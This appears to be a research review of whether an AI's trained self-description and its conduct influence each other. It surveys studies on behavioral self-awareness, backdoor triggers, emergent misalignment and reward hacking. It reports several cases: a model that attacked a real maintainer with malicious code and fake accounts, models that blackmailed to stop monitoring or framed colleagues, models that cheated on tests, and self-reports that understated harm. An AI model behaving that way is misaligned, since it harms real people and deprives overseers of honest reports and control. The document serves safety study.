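Dhoot and colleagues found that, in all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules for particular situations. But the larger Gemma was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models also became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. Making these choices is closer to acting than answering an inventory is, but the training already included decisions under uncertainty, and the money was imaginary.

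Risk aversion and a belief in one's own incapacity also differ from the values that matter most in an assistant. A model that withholds an answer because it expects to be wrong isn't sacrificing a goal. An honest model has to tell the truth even when a lie would help it reach its goal, and neither Maiya and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested a trained character in that situation. An experimenter could train one model on an honest character's brief reactions to everyday events and another on a dishonest character's reactions to the same events, with no mention of trade in either set. Each model could then run a vending business for several simulated months, and the experimenter would count how many supplier quotes each one made up.

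## From trained behavior to self-description

An experimenter can also train only a model's behavior and then ask the model about itself. Suppose rewards teach an assistant to bargain honestly, and no training text mentions honesty. The assistant's description of itself might or might not change too. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the founding experiment of this kind in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). They found that models could often describe behaviors they had learned only from examples, an ability known as behavioral self-awareness.

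### Describing a trained behavior

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and other large models on risky choices. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the examples included taking a 50 percent chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and the data didn't contain words like "risk." The model then took more risks, and when the researchers asked how it made decisions, its answers included the words "bold" and "risk-seeking." They trained another model on 6,000 programming requests paired with flawed code that the data didn't label as insecure. When they asked it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, its answer was 15.

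The prompts didn't include any of the model's own choices, so it couldn't infer the answer from them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that this leaves two explanations. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or the training that made it take risks may also have made it more likely to call itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models. Two of the experiments used models with 9 billion to 27 billion weights, and the other used 32 billion. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Is the code you write vulnerable?" In the third experiment, the model had learned a game in which it steers a person into saying a target word without saying the word or revealing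 the game. In one question, they listed ten words, including "pipe," "balloon" and the target "ring," and asked which one the model wanted the user to say.

The models' answers matched their training 100 percent of the time for risk, 82 percent for insecure code, and 72 and 68 percent for two target words in the game. A far smaller adapter did nearly as well. Some questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would often succeed on them, but it would pick "ring" from the list only a tenth of the time.

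Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can report something more exact than a general tendency. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each. A character always takes the option with the higher value:

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is an attribute of the option, such as ceiling height, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Each w is a random weight between −100 and 100 that never appears in the training text. The model can't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

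The experimenters estimated the weights behind each model's choices and compared them with the weights the model reported in separate conversations. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. For the original models' reports, it was 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. These reports are about roles the model plays, so they don't show that it can describe its preferences as an assistant equally well.

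A model's behavior can also change well before its self-description does. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and tested them during training. After 1,000 steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but never learned to report the weights accurately. Qwen3-32B's early failure to do so mostly disappeared when it could write out reasoning before it answered, perhaps because it could then work through some imagined choices.

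### Hidden triggers and open questions

Betley's team also trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular phrase. These models generally couldn't name their triggers. The failure resembles the one with the mayor of Icardsville, in that a model learns to produce the behavior when given the trigger, but not to recall the trigger when given the behavior. Training on reversed examples helped some large models name their triggers, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Poisoned to Aware* that it barely helped two small ones.

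Models also have difficulty reporting that they have a trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only after a trigger. It learned this behavior almost perfectly, but it answered questions about having such a trigger less accurately than the original model. When they trained the same model to be always risky or always safe, it could report which it was.

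The questions about risk also help the model a lot by naming the subject, so it only has to supply the direction. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) instead asked models open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics that appear only with certain prompts. Qwen3 models of three sizes described their trained behavior less than 10 percent of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

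Shenoy and colleagues then trained a single adapter on many models with known behaviors, so that a model with the adapter added would describe its own behaviors. On behaviors left out of this training, it succeeded 38 percent of the time in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77 percent in the largest. They also tried an adapter on a Llama model that another team had trained to exploit a flawed scoring system in many ways and to conceal this. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 implanted behaviors, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned their shared aim of getting a high score.

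### Misaligned models on themselves

The model trained on insecure code also rated its own alignment, meaning how well it fits human values and intentions, at 40 out of 100. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that this rating made the team think the model might really be misaligned. They then asked it ordinary questions and found misconduct they hadn't yet seen. For example, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set. Broad misbehavior after narrow training became known as emergent misalignment.

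Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such ratings track a model's conduct as it worsens and improves. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts about subjects such as crime and stereotypes, and scored the worst of ten answers to each. To measure self-description, they had the model rate itself in several ways. In one, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait it claimed to have. Both scales run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

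| Stage of training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | About 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Training only on wrong trivia answers raised self-ratings by 0.58 and harmfulness by 0.64, a ratio of about 0.9. This isn't quite a transfer ratio, because the harmful advice and the bad self-ratings are both side effects of the training. Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79.

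Despite this correlation, the self-ratings overstated how much the repair stage reduced harmfulness. Training on correct trivia answers reduced self-rated harmfulness by 0.48 but actual harmfulness by only 0.28. The largest model became nearly harmless again, but the two smaller ones did not. A developer who relied on the ratings would have thought the smaller models safer than they were.

Other training data can produce a mismatch between a model's conduct and its self-description from the start. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned AI 96 to 100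 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet the models trained on bad security and legal advice were among the most harmful, giving at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 97 and 92 percent of the test questions, respectively.

In another test, each model saw one of its own answers next to a substitute and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99 percent of the time. The model trained on insecure code picked its own very harmful answers only 14 percent of the time, but its own harmless answers 97 percent of the time.

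These results conflict less with the GPT-4.1 results than they seem to. On a graded scale, the three Qwen models that always chose the aligned AI rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before training. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated themselves similarly, at 0.36. A model at 0.36 has changed a lot but is still closer to "aligned," so a monitor can miss the change entirely with a two-option question and detect it with a graded scale.

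### Predicting ordinary behavior

Recent training had pushed each of these models in one direction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether ordinary models can describe their own behavior accurately. It used nine evaluations, covering problems such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. The tests included twelve models or model settings from six companies.

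In the sycophancy evaluation, for instance, a model answers an exam question correctly and the user then suggests a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gives in for each subject, asked it in a separate conversation to predict these rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often. The researchers also asked about "capable AI agents in general" and compared the model's answers with predictions from other models.

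| Information available | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Predictions from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the other model is Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same record in the role of an outside analyst. In the other two rows, the last column averages what other models said about themselves. With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general did as well as asking the model about itself, since the difference of 0.04 was within the margin of error. Each model's answers also fit other models' behavior (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but very little knowledge of how they themselves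 differ from it.

Part of this result arises because models find nearly the same exam subjects hard, so almost none of the variation there is specific to one model. But in the tests of rule-breaking with tools, most of the variation is specific to the model, and self-reports still correlated with behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08. Some models reported none of the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to the user 0 percent of the time in every subject.

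The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, didn't give detectably more accurate self-reports, though the test could have missed a small improvement. *The Quine Test* (2026) supports the main finding with a different method. When one model followed another's self-description, it behaved hardly any more like that other model than when it followed a third model's self-description.

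Blandfort and Pawar also measured four models' bias toward answering yes in 151 categories of question, then trained each model on records of its own bias in some of those categories. In the categories left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for a Gemma model and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for a DeepSeek model. Gemma's 0.76 before training is far above 0.04, but the behavior here is itself a way of answering questions, so the correlation is between what the model says about its answers and other things it says.

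The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. Llama's bias shifted by about 27 percentage points, so its predictions partly described its behavior before training. A second round of training on a record of the new behavior could shift it again. A different kind of training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next answer from 46 to 74 percent, but this barely generalized to its self-reports across the evaluations, which improved from 0.18 to 0.19.

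### Why both findings can be right

The two lines of research test different knowledge. A model trained on gambles has to identify which of two opposite tendencies it has, after every training example has pushed it toward the same one. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to predict in which of many situations they misbehave more. A model could correctly describe itself as sycophantic but be unable to predict whether it gives in more often on law than on chemistry. Blandfort and Pawar's main score also ignores the overall level, so a model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero even if that rate is right on average. This doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, because their predictions for harmful behavior were usually too low as well.

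Boldness is also a familiar trait. Pretraining text contains many people who act boldly and talk about it, so changing one can easily change the other. Giving in on law questions has no comparable link to a way of talking. But self-description doesn't always require a familiar trait, since GPT-4o partly reported random preferences about condos that no common word describes.

A model whose behavior has shifted a lot can report the change accurately, but doesn't always. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices had changed a great deal, but it still described them badly. The models trained on legal advice gave harmful answers yet chose the aligned description of themselves. Recent changes seem easier to report than old ones. Shenoy and colleagues found that models with their adapter described two implanted behaviors in 22 and 26 percent of answers when the behaviors were added after the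 adapter was trained, and in 8 and 10 percent when they had been present from the start.

Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general would also be useful for a model trained on gambles. If the model called all AI agents risk-seeking after training, its description of itself would be much less specific than it looks. This could happen, because Wu and colleagues found that training a model's own reactions also changed its answers about strangers.

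### Accuracy without self-inspection

A model can describe itself specifically and correctly without introspection. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training on harmful advice makes a model write as a malicious assistant. When someone asks such a model whether it is misaligned, it can answer as that character would, without examining its own workings. Similarly, a novelist can write how a gambler bets and what he says about himself without examining their own character.

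Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a control for this problem in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second does, it must be using something the training facts didn't supply, which researchers call privileged access. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama. The method worked only on simple features and failed when a prediction required reasoning about a long answer, such as a story.

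Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B had no such advantage when predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Li, Guo and colleagues did find an advantage, even over more capable models, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's own explanation predicts its behavior better than explanations from other models that gave the same answer. Models may therefore have privileged access to some facts about a single answer but not to their general tendencies.

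The control doesn't fit Betley's experiment well, because a second model fine-tuned on the same gambles would also become risk-seeking and would be right to say so. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection allows the second model to read the training data in its prompt instead. Any capable model that read hundreds of gambles would probably call the model trained on them risk-seeking, so on this definition the result isn't introspection. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), holds that the result does require privileged access. The published evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that one change in the model affects both its choices and its vocabulary.

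A stronger test uses changes in behavior that nobody could guess from the training data. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model that predicts its own answers on another model's answers to some questions. This also changed its answers to other questions, and its predictions followed those changes. Researchers could run a similar test in Betley's experiment by finding an unexpected side effect of the training on gambles and checking whether the model reports it.

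Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large. The rule would have privileged access and might always be right, but it would no more reflect on itself than a smoke alarm does. Showing that a model meets their standard would therefore require evidence about how it works inside, as well as accurate answers.

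Atkinson and colleagues took a step toward such evidence by checking whether the same parts of an adapter matter for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of importance, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and models with inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. The two groups overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. The model could be what they call a "correct confabulator," which reports accurately through an unrelated process.

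On a dispositional account of values, a model's tendency to call itself honest is a small part of valuing honesty, wherever the tendency comes from. But the source matters to a developer who wants to use the self-description to predict behavior in untested situations, because the developer needs to know whether the self-description would change if the behavior did.

### The two directions compared

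Transfer from words to actions is not reliably stronger or weaker than transfer from actions to words. From words to actions, the weakest result is a ratio of about 0.15 for descriptions of Pangolin, and the strongest comes from advice conversations that nearly eliminated blackmail. From actions to words, the weakest result comes from models that give harmful answers but always choose the aligned description, and the strongest from GPT-4.1 models whose self-ratings rose almost as much as their harmfulness. These comparisons are loose because the models, behaviors and scales all differ.

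A model's existing habits can block transfer from words to actions and from actions to words. In Meinke and Evans's experiment, statements about what an assistant should do had little effect against examples of refusing. Similarly, assistants have learned to describe themselves as harmless, which probably helps to explain why their self-reports are too favorable. Transfer from actions to words is therefore especially unreliable for bad behavior, where an accurate report would be most useful.

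No published study appears to have measured, for the same value in the same model, both how training behavior changes self-description and how training self-description changes behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to state their own rates of behavior and found that the behavior changed. They measured the size of the change, but not whether it brought the behavior closer to the rates the models had learned to state. Weckauff and colleagues came closest. They trained models on harmful advice, recorded how the models described themselves, and then fine-tuned the same models on 600 chats in which the assistant claims to be conscious. Both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment decreased.

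That second stage trained the model to make claims about consciousness, while the tests measured harm, so we can't calculate a pair of transfer ratios from the two stages. The content of the claims may not have mattered much, since training on chats in which the assistant denies being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount.

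## When the words change and the conduct does not

Training Claude to give good advice nearly ended blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but other changes in what models say have had little effect on what they do. How much these weaker results tell us about training depends on what the experimenter changed. Retraining a model's weights to change its words directly tests whether its actions change too. A prompt can change a model's words only while it remains in the conversation, so a prompt that fails to change conduct is weak evidence about training. Other researchers change nothing and compare a model's stated preferences with its actions, which measures whether the two agree but not whether changing the model's words would change its actions.

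### Assigning a personality in a prompt

The simplest way to change how a model describes itself is to tell it who it is. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve assistant models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a prompt describing either an agreeable character or one with strong self-regulation (control over oneself in pursuit of goals). The models then filled in two standard psychological questionnaires, one on self-regulation and one on five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness.

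Each character also had a matching task. Agreeable people tend to conform, so the experimenters tested the agreeable character for sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, and the experimenters recorded whether it switched. People with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, so the experimenters tested the other character's risk-taking with a card game. It chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing points for bad ones.

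Han and colleagues then checked how well each score revealed that a model had received the character prompt:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + βx + controls

Here x is the score on a trait or task, in standard deviations, and p is the probability that the model was answering under the character prompt. The constant a sets the starting odds, and the controls account for factors such as differences between models. Raising x by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β, so a β near 0 means the score barely helps predict whether the model was answering under the character prompt.

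| Character in the prompt | Score | β across three ways of writing the prompt | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | About 3.6 to 4.4 | Multiplied by 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | Multiplied by 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | About 2.2 to 2.9 | Multiplied by 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | Multiplied by 0.87 to 1.2 |

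The prompts changed the questionnaire answers much more than the behavior. But β measures how easy a change is to detect, not how large it is, so dividing one β by another does not give a transfer ratio.

The expected links between traits and tasks also came from studies of people. Describing an assistant as agreeable doesn't obviously imply that it will abandon its opinion on a moral dilemma. Some of the gap may therefore exist because models differ from people, not because they fail to act as they describe themselves. Even the questionnaire answers changed in unintended ways. The self-regulation prompt raised conscientiousness scores more than self-regulation scores and made the models describe themselves as less agreeable.

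Wu and colleagues found that prompts about a model's character, describing beliefs such as "I am incapable", can change its behavior on other tasks. But when they trained models on such beliefs, they found no consistent effect on conformity either, so conformity may be especially hard to change by changing a model's view of itself.

A prompt can also list values instead of describing a personality. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) worked out how each model ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They then put each model's ranking in its prompt and gave it dilemmas in which the values conflicted. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of the Claude models. An earlier study they cite had improved the match between choices and rankings by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent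 with six. Long rankings may be hard to apply, since 16 values make 120 possible pairs.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a more serious gap between words and conduct after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though this caused no real harm. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its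 generally released models were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario with a simulator in place of the internet. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

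With about four added details, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with 16 details, it attacked in every sample. The added evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions, so the equivalent of a transfer ratio for this prompt change would be about 0. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. It could therefore act on information in the summary, but an explicit prohibition affected its actions far more than evidence that someone would be hurt.

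Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the six models showed a clear gap. A seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

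The models' reasoning suggests how their actions came to differ from their answers. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about real harm. Unlike a direct question, the hacking task often did not make the model consider harm. Mythos 5 also tended to find bad reasons to believe the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such a tool would have the same file.

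Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to check this. If they are right, teaching a model which attacks are harmful won't help much when it already answers that question correctly. It would have to learn to check whether an attack is harmful while it works, which training on advice may have taught Claude to do.

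### What models prefer and what they work for

People often show that they value something by working harder for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), a study that Yujun Zhou helped conduct, tested whether language models do this too. The researchers showed seven models many pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. From each model's choices, they estimated every outcome's utility, a measure of how strongly the model favors it.

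The preferences were consistent in that a model that chose A over B and B over C also tended to choose A over C. Most were unsurprising, such as preferring to save more lives over fewer, or elephants over cockroaches. But the models also placed much more value on people from sub-Saharan Africa than on people from Western Europe, and on atheists and Muslims than on Christians. If such rankings influenced how models worked, some users could get worse help than others.

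The researchers then had the models write for imaginary competitions. In one, a model had to argue that cities should replace some street parking with bike lanes. The prompt said that if its essay won, a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas from dying. Each prize came from the top or bottom third of that model's preferences. Other competitions involved summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other models compared the two versions of each text, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

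None of the seven models wrote reliably better on any task when the prize was something it preferred. This could be because the models always write as well as they can, or because the judges can't detect small improvements. But when the researchers urged the models to use "the maximum care and effort," the models' writing improved on all four tasks. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved its essays and grant summaries. Harmful prizes, such as research on weapons that target ethnic groups, made the writing worse overall, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

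The researchers also tracked 59 measurable features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words. Urging the models to try harder moved 88 percent of the features in the direction the judges favored. Preferred prizes moved 52.5 percent that way, about what chance would produce, and harmful prizes moved 41 percent. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger improvements, and models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives than when the prompt mentioned no prize.

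One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing, and that suspicion rarely appeared in the models' reasoning. This only partly answers the objection, because safety training may make a model reluctant to help with a weapon even in an obvious fiction, while it has no reason to write a better essay for a fictional panda.

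Another reader asked how people behave in similar competitions, which the researchers hadn't tested. People might not write noticeably better essays about bike lanes to help pandas either. An assistant might also do every job equally well on principle. A surgeon who likes one patient better than another should operate on both with the same care, and doing so doesn't show that her preference isn't real. Equal effort on principle fits the results for preferred prizes, though the results for harmful prizes show that the models' effort sometimes depends on what it will bring about.

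A third reader cited a March 2026 study as contrary evidence. It has a section headed "Motivation Self-Reports Align With Choice." The researchers answered that they had kept the task the same and changed only the outcome. A model that reports how much it likes a task may partly be predicting how well it will perform, which could explain why the report matches its choices. Both findings could be right, since a model's reports about tasks could predict its choices even if its ranking of animals has no effect on its writing.

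The harmful prizes also suggest that words and conduct agree more for some values than for others. Developers train models extensively to avoid helping with weapons, and the models both reject outcomes involving weapons and work less well when those outcomes are the prize. Presumably no developer trains a model to value one religion's followers over another's. A model that produces such a ranking only when asked could lack most of the other dispositions that make up valuing.

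### How the answer options can create a gap

A preference for pandas might partly be a product of the question. A model that has to choose between two outcomes will name one even if it has no preference, and then there is no preference to motivate better writing. Consistent choices make this less likely when the outcomes differ greatly, such as saving one life or a thousand, but choices between closer outcomes may mean little.

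The same problem affects studies of the gap between stated and revealed preferences. In economics, a stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked language models 23 general questions and compared the answers with the models' choices in specific situations. The models almost always had to pick one of two answers. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general and specific questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

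Some of these differences are not real inconsistencies. One general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the specific version, the model was told it was Peter and had to choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still choose the richer woman as Peter without contradicting itself. Another general question was whether models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the specific version, the model had to refer to a nurse or an engineer as "she" or "he," with no neutral option.

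Mahajan and colleagues tested how much the available answers matter. They asked 24 models to compare pairs of values in the abstract, then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. This gave two rankings of the 16 values, which they compared with Spearman's rank correlation. When no values are tied, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 680

Here d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings, and 680 is the constant for a list of 16 values. ρ is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

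When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value every time, its ρ was about 0.2, a typical difference of nearly six places. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and ranked the values using only the decisive answers. This raised Llama's ρ to about 0.7, a typical difference of between three and four places, although its choices in the dilemmas hadn't changed. More capable models also tended to have a higher ρ with this method, but not when they had to pick every time.

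Letting the models give neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced ρ to around zero or below for many of them. Some models gave so many neutral answers that their rankings depended on the few remaining choices. A model that answers "it depends" both in the abstract and in nearly every dilemma is consistent, but this method can give it a ρ near zero. So the same models can appear to have a large or small gap depending on which answers they are allowed to give.

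The models only chose between described actions, so none of these comparisons tested how they act. The difference between the two rankings can still matter to users who ask for advice, but it doesn't show that a model professes one value and acts on another.

Too little variation in a model's answers can also hide a connection between what it says and what it does. Han and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of their personalities predicted their behavior on five tasks, without assigning them a persona in the prompt. Only about 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction found in people. But they estimated these relationships within each model, using differences between prompts, sampling settings and repeated runs. Assistant models describe themselves very consistently, so their answers may have varied too little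 to show whether behavior varied with them.

### Documents that approve of reward hacking

Retraining a model to express a different opinion avoids most of these problems, because the experimenter knows what changed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) did this with opinions about reward hacking. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can become misaligned in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with criminals or trying to escape oversight. Developers can often prevent this with an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but because it has permission, it presumably doesn't learn to be the kind of AI that breaks rules.

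Jose and Stastny wanted to give this permission in advance, to protect a model during later training they didn't control. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The synthetic documents present reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 about how the AI industry learned to value systems that find loopholes.

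The training changed what the model said about reward hacking on all eleven of the researchers' tests, most of which they adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. The trained model endorsed reward hacking when asked directly, relied on the idea in related tasks and defended it through a four-turn debate, all significantly more often than the original model. It also judged cheating programs more favorably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's. On average, it was more positive about reward hacking than the original model was under one of the two inoculation prompts.

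They then trained both versions of Llama with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A program could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by containing the expected answers, and the prompt described both tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers measured their misalignment with a score from 0 to 1:

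score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈ + m + f) ÷ 10

The eight r terms are ratings of different kinds of misconduct in 101 simulated situations. The term m is how often the model misbehaves when it could use blackmail to stop a new system for monitoring AIs. The term f is how often it invents a violation to frame a colleague when it acts as a trading assistant.

After learning to cheat, the four models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five models trained without documents or an inoculation prompt, which scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126, or 0.008, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. If the documents had worked like an inoculation prompt, they should have lowered the score. Models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same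 as models that never learned to cheat.

Some of the difference was there before the reinforcement learning began. After training on the documents alone, the rate of misconduct in the monitoring test rose from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the overall score. Jose and Stastny don't know why, though they suggest that the model may see the opinion in the documents as a bad one. Without that test, the increase during reinforcement learning is easier to see:

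| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the researchers trained the document model on a version of the problems without the loopholes, its score rose only to 0.334. Most of the increase in the table therefore came from learning to cheat, not from reinforcement learning in general.

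### Present conduct and later learning

The documents changed how the model approached related tasks and made it misbehave in the monitoring test. The model also learned to cheat in fewer training steps than the original, with nearly every run cheating after 10 to 15 steps, though this may be partly because the documents described the tricks. But the documents did not change what the model learned from being rewarded for cheating.

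A model can pass tests of what it says and does today but respond badly to its next round of training. Suppose two poker players both say that bluffing is just part of the game, and both are honest with colleagues at work. After a year of winning by bluffing, one is still honest with colleagues and the other has started lying to them. Their earlier words and actions gave no sign of this difference. A developer who plans further training therefore needs to test separately how the model responds to it.

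The magazine article may have contributed to the failure by praising systems that find loopholes and tell their developers about them. One of the belief tests likewise describes an AI that writes a detailed report on the flaw it found. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for exploiting the tests whether or not it reported the flaw. A model that had learned to distinguish reported exploits from unreported ones could classify its own cheating as contrary to what the documents recommend. Its favorable opinions of the cheating programs are evidence against this explanation. Still, Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better.

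### Forming an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that the model presumably learned from web text in pretraining to link reward hacking with other kinds of bad AI behavior. This link may be why learning to cheat spreads to other behavior in the first place. The documents would have had to override it, but Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened it instead, and that the stronger link outweighed any protective effect.

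To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote about 19,000 more, totaling 59 million tokens. These claim that AIs that exploit loopholes also tend toward consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right or wrong. One document is a museum label about the discovery of this supposed link. The original Llama had no such link, since learning to cheat didn't meaningfully change how often it gave consequentialist reasons when answering ethical questions.

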